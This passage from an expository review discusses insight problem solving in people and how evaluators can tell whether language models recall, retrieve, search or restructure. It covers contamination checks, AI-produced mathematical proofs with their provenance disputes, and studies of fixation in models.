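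In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program that looks for lines between dots and checks them against the criterion. If none pass, it compares its best lines so far and tries extending one, which can reach a point outside the square. Like people, it solves the problem in fewer than 5% of runs and often returns to lines inside the square. When extra dots mark the missing turning points, it succeeds within two runs.

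The researchers suggest that the nine-dot problem may not need an explanation based on prior knowledge. But the program starts with nine places where a line can end and later adds others, using an operation its designers supplied. This changes how it represents the problem. The program therefore shows that failed search can trigger restructuring and provide material for it, rather than that restructuring is unnecessary.

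### Tests of the two theories

The eight-coin problem has produced evidence for both sides. The solver has to move two coins so that each of the eight coins touches exactly three others. The solution is to form two groups of three touching coins and put a fourth coin on top of each. In *Dynamics and Constraints in Insight Problem Solving*, Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor (2002) varied the starting arrangement. Fewer people solved the problem when the arrangement allowed moves that seemed to make progress but guaranteed failure, as progress monitoring predicts.

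In *Cognitive mechanisms of insight* (2013), Öllinger, Jones and colleagues then designed six new versions of the problem to look for other causes of difficulty. They found that people assumed the coins had to lie flat, which is a constraint to relax, and saw the coins in groups they had to break up, which is a chunk to decompose. The moves people chose also seemed to depend more on how they represented the problem than on which move made the most progress. The 2002 result still needs explaining, but tempting moves could delay people without causing them to overlook stacking.

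Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, compared the theories on a game that neither had been applied to before. The player slides cars forwards and backwards to clear a path for a taxi out of a car park. In the critical puzzle, the player has to move the taxi itself before the path is clear, but most people think of the taxi as something to move only at the end.

Jones gave 39 students four practice puzzles that didn't require this trick, then the critical one that did. The first group's practice puzzles got progressively harder. The second group had the same practice but saw the critical puzzle rotated by 90 degrees, and the third had only easy practice. Apart from the rotation, the critical puzzle's layout was the same for everyone, so progress monitoring predicts no difference between the groups. Jones argued from Ohlsson's theory that rotation would encourage people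 to see the puzzle afresh and that easy practice would activate less of the knowledge that hinders a solution. Seven of the 13 students in the first group solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 12 of 13 in each of the other groups.

This supports representational change, though the groups were small and Ohlsson's theory does not obviously imply that easy practice should help. The same data support progress monitoring. Jones inferred how far ahead people were looking from where they spent the most time stuck. All 11 students who seemed to look three moves ahead solved the puzzle, in an average of 21 moves. Of the 20 who seemed to look less far ahead, 14 solved it, in an average of 37 moves. Jones concluded that progress monitoring explains when people start looking for a new approach, and representational change explains how they find one.

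Five of the eight students who failed had moved the taxi before receiving the hint, but put it back each time. They also paid less attention than successful students to the cars that the taxi's move would free. An evaluator who sees a model make the critical move should therefore check whether the model then uses what that move makes possible.

Kershaw and Ohlsson suggested that the hidden assumption in the nine-dot problem is that lines must turn on a dot, rather than that they must stay inside the square. This would explain why permission to leave the square helps so little. With Coyne, they then tested whether the problem has several sources of difficulty. Among people who practised turning on blank paper, 12 of 80 solved the problem, compared with one of 80 who practised turning on dots. Learning the shape of the solution also had a small effect. Seven of 60 people who learned it solved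 the problem, compared with one of 60 who learned an irrelevant shape. Combined training was far more effective, with 40% of people solving the problem.

People given the combined training saw the shape of the solution and were told that they needed this shape and should turn in empty space. The 40% success rate shows that most of the difficulty remains after people drop one assumption, and that even a nearly complete answer can be hard to use. It does not measure unprompted restructuring, because the people who succeeded had been given both the drawing and the advice.

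Matchstick puzzles again suggest that both theories are partly right. Ormerod and MacGregor gave people a puzzle whose solution has two equals signs. Only 12% solved it when the numbers were small, but 62% solved a version with a large number that made the two sides very unequal. The large number drew attention to the stick they had to move. When the puzzle already had two equals signs, 72% succeeded with small numbers and 77% with large ones. The unfamiliar form of the answer was therefore a major obstacle, as Ohlsson's theory predicts, and the search for progress helped people get past it. But each figure comes from a single puzzle, and Öllinger and colleagues had found almost no effect of progress in their two-move puzzles.

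Restructuring can also leave the solver with a lot of searching to do. In the ten-penny problem, the solver has to arrange ten pennies in five rows of four, and the solution is a five-pointed star. Most people start by placing single pennies, but thinking of five crossing lines with a penny at each crossing leaves far fewer arrangements to consider. Öllinger and colleagues gave some of their 120 participants the hint to use lines. All but one of those who got the hint stopped relying only on single pennies, but the new representation was not enough to solve the problem. To guide their search, they also needed the rule that each line should cross all the others. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich found a similar pattern in a study of 168 people working on a different puzzle. Hints about search and hints about the representation had little effect separately but helped when combined.

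### The mutilated checkerboard

These studies treat search as happening within a representation. The mutilated checkerboard puzzle makes it harder to distinguish search from restructuring. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the board.

Most people start by placing dominoes, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. The colours of the squares give a short proof that no arrangement covers the board. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, but the two removed corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. To find this proof, the solver has to switch from looking for an arrangement to counting colours.

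In 1990, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon found that people solved the problem more easily when the colours, or words used in place of colours, were more noticeable. They described the shift to counting as another kind of search, through possible representations instead of possible moves. Noticing what stays the same across failed attempts is a useful guide in this search. For example, the two squares left over after placing 30 dominoes always have the same colour.

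If Kaplan and Simon are right that restructuring is a form of search, it makes little sense to ask which of the two a solver used. But we can still ask where the solver got the new representation. Someone trained for mathematics competitions may try standard tricks in turn, such as colouring a board or looking for a quantity that never changes. Another person may notice the leftover squares and work out the argument from there. Both change their representation, but the first person retrieves the new one and the second builds it from failed attempts.

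A solver cannot try every possible representation. Wareham analysed a formal version of the theory that combines search with restructuring, and found that solving problems this way is impractical in general for large problems. Something has to narrow the choice of representation, and an evaluator can ask whether it was a stored trick, a hint or a pattern in earlier failures.

### Working definitions for a model

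The definitions below reserve "search" for trying options within a fixed representation, which is the clearest usage for evaluating a model. Any change from one representation to another counts as restructuring. What produced the change is a separate question.

| Explanation | What the model does | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the answer | Reproduces a solution from its training material, perhaps with superficial changes | It also solves altered versions in which the old steps no longer work |
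| Retrieval of a reframing | Uses a stored trick that identifies the assumption to drop, then works out the rest | A thorough check finds no such trick for this kind of problem in the training material |
| Search | Finds the solution among options that its first representation allowed | Its early attempts all follow an assumption that the solution breaks |
| Unprompted restructuring | Starts with a representation that excludes the solution and changes it without a hint or a stored trick | Options of the decisive kind appear from the start, or the trick is in the training material |

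An evaluator should apply these definitions to each step of a solution, because a single solution can involve more than one of these processes. For example, a model might retrieve the idea of using crossing lines in the ten-penny problem and then search for the right arrangement.

The evaluator also has to decide how specific a stored trick must be to count as a stored reframing. Every large training corpus contains the advice to question one's assumptions, but that advice should not count because it does not identify which assumption is wrong. "Draw outside the square" should count for the nine-dot problem because it identifies the wrong assumption. A trick from a different dot puzzle is a borderline case, and the evaluator should decide how to classify it before seeing the model's answers.

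## What checks for recall can rule out

Psychologists who study insight usually ask participants whether they already know the puzzle and exclude those who do. A language model's answer to that question is unreliable because the model has no list of the documents it was trained on. It may answer no and still reproduce a solution from those documents. Evaluators therefore need other ways to check for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data.

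Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* that the training and testing of language models reward correct outcomes without examining how the model reached them, and so cannot distinguish reasoning from memorisation, even when the model scores highly.

Psychologists exclude people who already know the solution, but someone who has never seen the nine-dot problem may still remember the trick from a similar puzzle. Checks on models also fail to rule out this kind of recall.

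### Searching the training material

The most direct check is to search the training corpus for distinctive strings of words from a problem and its solution. This works only if the developer publishes the corpus, and the leading companies do not. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does publish the training text of its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words of training text for exact matches to parts of a model's answer.

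If a search of the training data finds the solution, the model could have recalled it. Finding nothing doesn't rule out recall, because the puzzle may still be there in other words or another language. For example, a search for the nine-dot problem would miss a riddle about a farmer who has to plough past nine trees in four straight furrows. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, which a search for matching text did not catch, and its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model.

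A stored reframing is even harder to find because it has no fixed wording. For example, "extend the lines", "use the margin" and a diagram of an arrow could all reveal the nine-dot trick.

Researchers can also estimate which training documents affected an answer, whatever the documents' wording. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated how much a model's output would have changed if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion adjustable parameters, using a sample of the training text containing 2.5 billion tokens (small pieces of text). When the models answered factual questions, each answer depended on a different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. On simple mathematical tasks, the most influential documents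 usually did not contain the answer. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of these documents demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or a piece of code.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that this way of reasoning is "unlike retrieval", by which they mean what the last section called recall of the answer. But a model that learns a formula from one document and applies it to new numbers has still retrieved a method, so their finding is evidence that the model retrieves methods rather than answers. The tasks were also routine and needed no change of representation, so the study provides no evidence about where a model gets a reframing.

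Other researchers have since controlled what a network trains on. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes training on "procedural data", sequences that a simple algorithm generates, such as strings in an artificial language. Although these sequences have no subject matter, training on particular kinds of them made networks markedly better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short phase of such training, before training on the usual text, also improved what larger models learned from language, code and mathematics.

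Neither paper tests insight problems. But if a network can learn a useful way of handling information from sequences that contain no facts, puzzles or advice, some of what a model brings to a new problem will not match any passage in its training corpus. An evaluator who finds no stored trick has therefore ruled out only a trick that someone wrote down. The model's approach may still come from training rather than from anything it learned from its failed attempts.

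### Changing the wording

Most evaluators cannot see the training corpus, but they can change the story or numbers in a well-known problem, keep its structure, and measure how far accuracy falls. The reasoning is that a model that worked out the original should also solve the altered version, while one that remembered it should do worse.

*When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) applies this check to constraint programming, in which a person writes down a problem's unknowns and the conditions they must meet, and a standard program finds values that fit. The problem itself imposes these conditions, unlike the constraints in Ohlsson's theory, which the problem solver adds. The test used the first ten problems in CSPLib, a public library, plus Sudoku. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each had one attempt at turning a plain description of each version into a formal specification.

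In the first set of altered versions, the researchers changed only the setting. Sudoku became a puzzle about placing queens with different garments on a nine-by-nine chessboard. In the second set, they also added a misleading sentence. In the chessboard puzzle, this was a request for as many different garments as possible, which makes the puzzle sound like a search for the best arrangement, although any valid arrangement would do.

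Claude 4 specified all 11 original problems correctly. When the setting changed, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the best score, with 8 out of 11. When the researchers added the misleading sentences, DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, with only 5.

Pellegrino and Mauro also looked for signs of contamination without access to the training text. They gave each model the first half of a CSPLib description and asked it to write the rest. GPT-4 produced something close to the original for four of the ten problems, Claude 4 for five and DeepSeek-R1 for six. They judged closeness by eye, and sometimes generously. For example, they accepted a continuation in which every pair of golfers plays together exactly once, which is stricter than the original requirement that no two golfers play in the same group more than once. They also allow that one of DeepSeek-R1's successes may have been luck, because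 the continuation was generic.

Memory may have helped the models with one problem, in which a factory has to build a set number of cars of each type. All three models specified it correctly. In the altered version, which was about knapsacks, all three made the same mistake of treating the separate targets for each type as a single total. The sentences about these targets are similar in the two versions, and neither is very clear. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the models had already learned the car problem. If so, the models could fill in from memory what the description left vague, which they couldn't do for the knapsacks.

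The misleading sentences are harder to interpret, because accuracy can fall when a description is less clear or more misleading as well as when a remembered solution is lost. The sentence added to the knapsack problem was an instruction to the company to make its products "so that they can maximise the amount of items each knapsack can contain". All three models then specified a maximisation problem. Many people might do the same, but the study did not test any.

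Even people who understand a problem slow down when its surface changes, as students did on Type C in the second matchstick experiment. An evaluator should therefore expect rewording to lower a model's performance somewhat, and check whether the drop is larger than it is in people.

A model that solves a disguised puzzle may still have recalled the solution. All three models gave the chessboard puzzle the same specification they had given Sudoku, apart from the variable names, and GPT-4 explicitly identified it as a variation on Sudoku. Once a model recognises the original puzzle, it can recall the old solution. Changing the numbers guards against this better because it makes the old answer wrong, but the old method still works. A check can rule out recall of the whole solution only if it changes the puzzle enough that the old steps fail.

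These three models are no longer current, so their scores are a poor guide to how newer ones would do. If a stronger model did well on every version, it would still be unclear whether it reasoned better or was better at recognising familiar problems.

### Problems newer than the model

An evaluator can avoid contamination more cleanly by using problems that did not exist when the developer collected the training text. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released the problems. They compared the results with scores on a 2024 competition and found strong signs that models had trained on the older problems.

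However, competition problems are rarely completely new. After the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, people found close versions of some of its problems on older web pages. The setters had not copied them. Thousands of people write such problems, and only a limited number of ideas suit a short exam.

Research questions are less likely to have duplicates. For the First Proof exercise of February 2026, a group of mathematicians chose ten questions from their own work. They had not published their answers, and they posted them in encrypted form so that anyone could try an AI system on the questions before seeing the solutions. If none of the answers had appeared elsewhere, this design rules out recall of the answer about as well as any test of a current model can.

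A cut-off date also doesn't guarantee that a model has seen no later text. Developers may use newer text in later stages of training, and a model that can search the web can read newer text while it is working. An evaluator has to switch off such tools or record everything the model reads.

A new problem may still require a known trick. If someone invented a matchstick equation today whose solution had two equals signs, it would pass every test of novelty, but a model that had read about Type C problems could solve it by recalling that operators can change. Using new problems therefore rules out only the first of the four rows in the last section's table.

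### Problems nobody had solved

Famous open problems seem to offer the strongest guarantee against recall, since a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist, but only if someone has established that none exists. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that it had found published solutions he had not known about. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom was unaware of a solution.

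Later results were new. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* notes that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem from 1946. That September, the company announced a much larger result.

That result settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes as one of six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can blow up. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and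 faster, while its total energy stays finite. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI describes the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, the company set groups of AI agents (copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages) to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found that these blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after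 the start, having sent 2.7 million messages.

No published proof existed, so the agents did not recall one, but they may still have retrieved other material. They could read a stored copy of the internet, which included decades of research on these equations. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits the general approach, known as forcing, to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

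The agents also had help with the choice of representation. Two of the four versions of the official problem ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and the other two ask for a case where it breaks down, with an outside force allowed. OpenAI assigned the two kinds of version to separate groups of agents. Agents told to look for a breakdown did not have to give up the belief that the flow stays smooth, or work out for themselves that they could add a force. In Ohlsson's terms, the prompt had removed two constraints that might have held back a solver who began by expecting the flow to stay smooth.

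An effort this large also looks much like search, with thousands of agents trying different approaches at once. Some of them may have restructured the problem. The prompts that passed findings between groups drew on the agents' own partial results, and Ormerod and MacGregor, for instance, think new representations come from partial results and failures. To find out whether any agents restructured the problem, an evaluator would have to trace the decisive ideas back through the 2.7 million messages.

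The proof itself gives limited help, because people cannot say which of its main ideas were already in the literature until they can say what those ideas are. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but find it very hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

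The second result concerns a much more familiar task, finding a minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. A randomised method already ran in linear time, but the best method without random choices took very slightly more, so its running time grew a little faster than the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, dated 23 November 2026, gives a linear-time method that makes no random choices.

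The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had spent about two years on the problem, quotes their account of the work in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to check the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

This statement comes close to ruling out a hint from the people involved, which the Navier–Stokes case leaves open. It does not rule out methods from the many earlier papers on spanning trees. Because the authors rewrote the argument, the published version is a poor record of how the model reached it. An evaluator would want the original working, to see whether the model's first attempts left out the kind of step that later proved decisive.

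Experts can sometimes identify old and new parts in such a proof. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP≠VNP, which implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Aaronson writes that both proofs seem to involve a difficult step of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation dates from the nineteenth century and constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. So the final step was standard, and much of the difficulty lay in getting the problem into a form where diagonalisation would work. Finding that form could be restructuring or a search through known ways of compressing things.

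The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October, among 372 results, is better evidence of something new. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information), which was neither of the two codes she would have expected. If she is right, the model did not take this construction ready-made from the literature. But she wrote this on the night of the proof's release, when nobody had yet understood it. A new construction also need not come from restructuring, because a long enough search within one representation can produce one too.

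### Disputes over where the ideas came from

Unpublished work can also reach a model. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working together on the approach that OpenAI's proof used. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, they proved on 15 August that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They had not published this when OpenAI began its effort. OpenAI says that it started after hearing rumours about Millennium problems and later realised that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge.

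Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on these sessions and got no answer. He also says he does not know whether the company used his data and is not accusing anyone. But he found it suspicious that OpenAI had chosen forcing, because he knew of almost nobody else working on it.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its first statement, the company said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later told *The New York Times*, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but OpenAI did not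 mention earlier drafts in that statement.

The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and points out that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force. Scientific American reports that the Euler proofs used different methods, but that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to the pair's.

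Even if OpenAI's denial is correct in every detail, the agents could have found the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the public literature, so the choice of forcing would not show that they thought of it themselves. If the denial is wrong, a nearly complete argument may have been in the model's training data. An outsider cannot tell which is true from the finished proof alone, and would need OpenAI's records of its training data and of what the agents read.

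A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. But a team at the University of Copenhagen had already made a matching, unpublished discovery and had shared its research with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at Copenhagen, called the two findings essentially the same. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic had suggested.

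The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is right, the Copenhagen team's messages did not supply the discovery. Mestre's explanation would still be possible, because a person who tells agents where to look can supply the decisive idea without any help from the training data. An evaluator therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the training data. Even an important discovery may not need a change of representation, and this one may have come from searching a database long enough for a pattern to stand out.

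### Models trained on old text

A more radical way to control what a model knows is to train it only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The solution could not have leaked into the training text through web posts or user chats, and the evaluator would know exactly what the training text left out.

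Such a test would exclude recall of the finished theory, but much of the reframing was already in print by 1911. Einstein had argued in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, so gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. Bringing these together would be remarkable, but a model that did so could have retrieved several of the decisive ideas. It could not have read that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The evaluator would have to decide beforehand to count this as the relevant change of representation, and perhaps try an earlier cut-off to see whether the model could also manage without Einstein's 1907 paper.

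Researchers have begun to build small models of this kind. The Ranke-4B family, announced in December 2025, has versions whose training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. With four billion parameters, they are far smaller than the systems that solved the problems described above. If one of them failed to derive general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak at physics, so the failure would not be evidence about restructuring. A larger model would need much more text, and far less survives from before 1911 than developers now collect from the web.

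It is also hard to keep later ideas out of old text. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern preface, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date for a later edition. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions with examples recently written by people or other models, and these can introduce later ideas. The people who write the test questions also know general relativity. If they asked a model with a 1911 cut-off whether gravity might be a property of the geometry of space and time, the question would give it the reframing.

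## Fixed constraints and fixed chunks in language models

According to the first half of Ohlsson's theory, experience leads people to make assumptions that are not part of the problem. If language models do the same, they should sometimes show fixation, which means persisting with a familiar approach that does not fit the problem.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated fixation in 1942 with water-jar puzzles. Participants have three jars of known size and must measure out a given amount. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units is quicker. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while nearly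 everyone who had not practised it found the short one. Many of the practised group then failed a problem that only the short method could solve.

Luchins produced this habit in minutes, but the assumptions that Ohlsson's theory describes come from years of dealing with doors, boxes and sums. A model could likewise pick up a habit from earlier messages in a conversation or from its training.

### Habits from earlier in a conversation

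In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the Luchins effect in sums with a missing number. The sevens cancel in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, so the solver only has to add 5 and 9, but there is no such shortcut in 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. Someone who has just worked through several sums without the shortcut may overlook it when it is available.

Haq and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o six sums of each kind, in both orders and with two styles of prompt. Seeing the long sums first lowered accuracy on the shortcut sums in only one of six comparisons, from one correct answer to none, and accuracy rose in four. The researchers still conclude that the models had mental sets, because the models used three steps instead of one when the prompt asked them to reason in writing. But the models used three steps whichever sums came first, so the prompt,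 rather than the earlier sums, explains the extra steps.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clear effect. It gave models the record of a conversation in which one strategy had kept working, then asked a question that needed a different one. In one example, the task is to make 24 from a set of numbers. The earlier puzzles need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The new one gives 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the solution uses a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). The rules allow factorials, so a solver who considers only the four basic operations has added a constraint. Gemini 3 Flash found the solution when it saw the puzzle alone, but missed it after reading the earlier ones.

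On 350 questions of this general kind, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without the earlier conversation and 44% with it. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 63% to 51%. These scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so they are not the share of questions solved.

A long conversation might also distract a model without causing fixation. Wang and colleagues tested this with a different kind of trap, in which a rule from an old task no longer applies. A harmless conversation left the score at 94%, while the misleading one cut it to 31%, so distraction probably doesn't explain the whole drop on the puzzles either. But the researchers designed every question as a trap, so the results don't show how often models become fixated in ordinary use.

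Models can also persist with an approach after it has begun to fail. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave AI agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. After a change, MiMo-v2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each settled into calling the same groups on every turn in 66% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50% and GPT-5.5 in 9%. When the newly reliable group had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns and the others between 39% and 66%.

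GPT-5.5 managed this mostly by calling several groups at once rather than settling on the one that worked. Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. On a measure of how consistently an agent used the reliable group, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two agents' scores barely changed. However, the agents knew about all three groups from the start, so they could choose a different one without dropping an assumption that had hidden it from them.

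### Habits from training

An experimenter can remove whatever in a puzzle triggers a misleading association, even though they cannot undo a finished model's training. In one round of the quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort 16 words into four groups, and the setters include red herrings. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like historical figures, but Castro belongs with Chelsea and Canal Street in a group of gay neighbourhoods.

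Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, tested models on 494 of these walls. GPT-4 solved at most seven, compared with 285 for the contestants. When the researchers swapped groups between walls, which removed many of the red herrings, GPT-4 solved up to 68. On new walls made of synonyms and words from one category, with no red herrings, it solved up to 471. The swapped walls are the better test of the red herrings' effect because they keep the original groups, while the synonym walls also have much simpler connections. Red herrings caused some of the failures, but GPT-4 still failed most of the swapped walls, which had fewer of them. The study used the GPT-4 of March 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

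Other researchers change a familiar puzzle so that its well-known answer is wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should not switch, so a model that treats it as the ordinary problem will give the wrong advice.

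In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, with their extended reasoning modes off, and 100 people answered six riddles each. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The table shows four of the nine models.

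| Solver | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated a riddle with no trick as if it had one. People stuck on a riddle usually make the opposite mistake and hold on to the ordinary reading. In both cases, the solver assumes something the riddle does not require.

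The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which connects the errors on altered riddles to training. But a model can memorize a riddle well and still solve a variation of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of the riddles, yet their scores on the altered ones differed by 51 points.

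The comparison with people is not entirely even, because each person saw original and altered riddles in one session and could have realised that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle separately.

Unaltered riddles are now fairly easy for leading models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on puzzles written by people. In a set of 193 puzzles, there were 17 that no model solved, and only three of those were among the set's 75 riddles. Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28% of all the puzzles. Shared assumptions from similar training could explain this overlap, but so could some puzzles being harder than others. Success on unaltered riddles also doesn't show how these models would do on altered ones.

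Fixation also occurs in technical work. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models solve 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science by writing code. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% right, and changing the numbers or the wording made almost no difference to any model. But when a condition in the problem ruled out the usual method, even leading models often used it anyway, sometimes against an explicit instruction. A model can therefore pass a test for recall that rewords the problems and still be fixated on a method.

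The format of a question can hide this. Ran and colleagues found that offering a choice of answers raised measured accuracy by 12 to 39 percentage points on identical problems. With riddles, the choices may contain the new representation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gives the example of a dog that crosses a river without using the bridge or getting wet. The original riddle asks how the dog did it, while the rewritten version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The solver no longer has to think of ice.

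### Misreadings and sensible guesses

A model may give the old answer to an altered puzzle because it missed the altered word or treated it as a typing error, not because it is fixated.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate misreading from fixation. They altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer applied. A second language model then read the first 15 paragraphs of each reasoning trace and judged whether the solver had understood the altered condition. They calculated accuracy only for attempts that passed this check, to exclude plain misreadings.

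Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a related model with further training in long reasoning, were both tested on 34 altered competition problems. Qwen2.5 interpreted the new condition correctly in 76% of attempts and QwQ in 82%. Among those attempts, Qwen2.5 got 59% right and QwQ 49%. On 50 problems from a second collection, the figures were 56% and 48%. Many errors therefore came after a correct reading. Training in long reasoning did not eliminate fixation, but the margins of error overlap, so the results do not establish that it made fixation worse.

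The possibility of a typing error needs a different answer. In one altered puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. In another case, a model took the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

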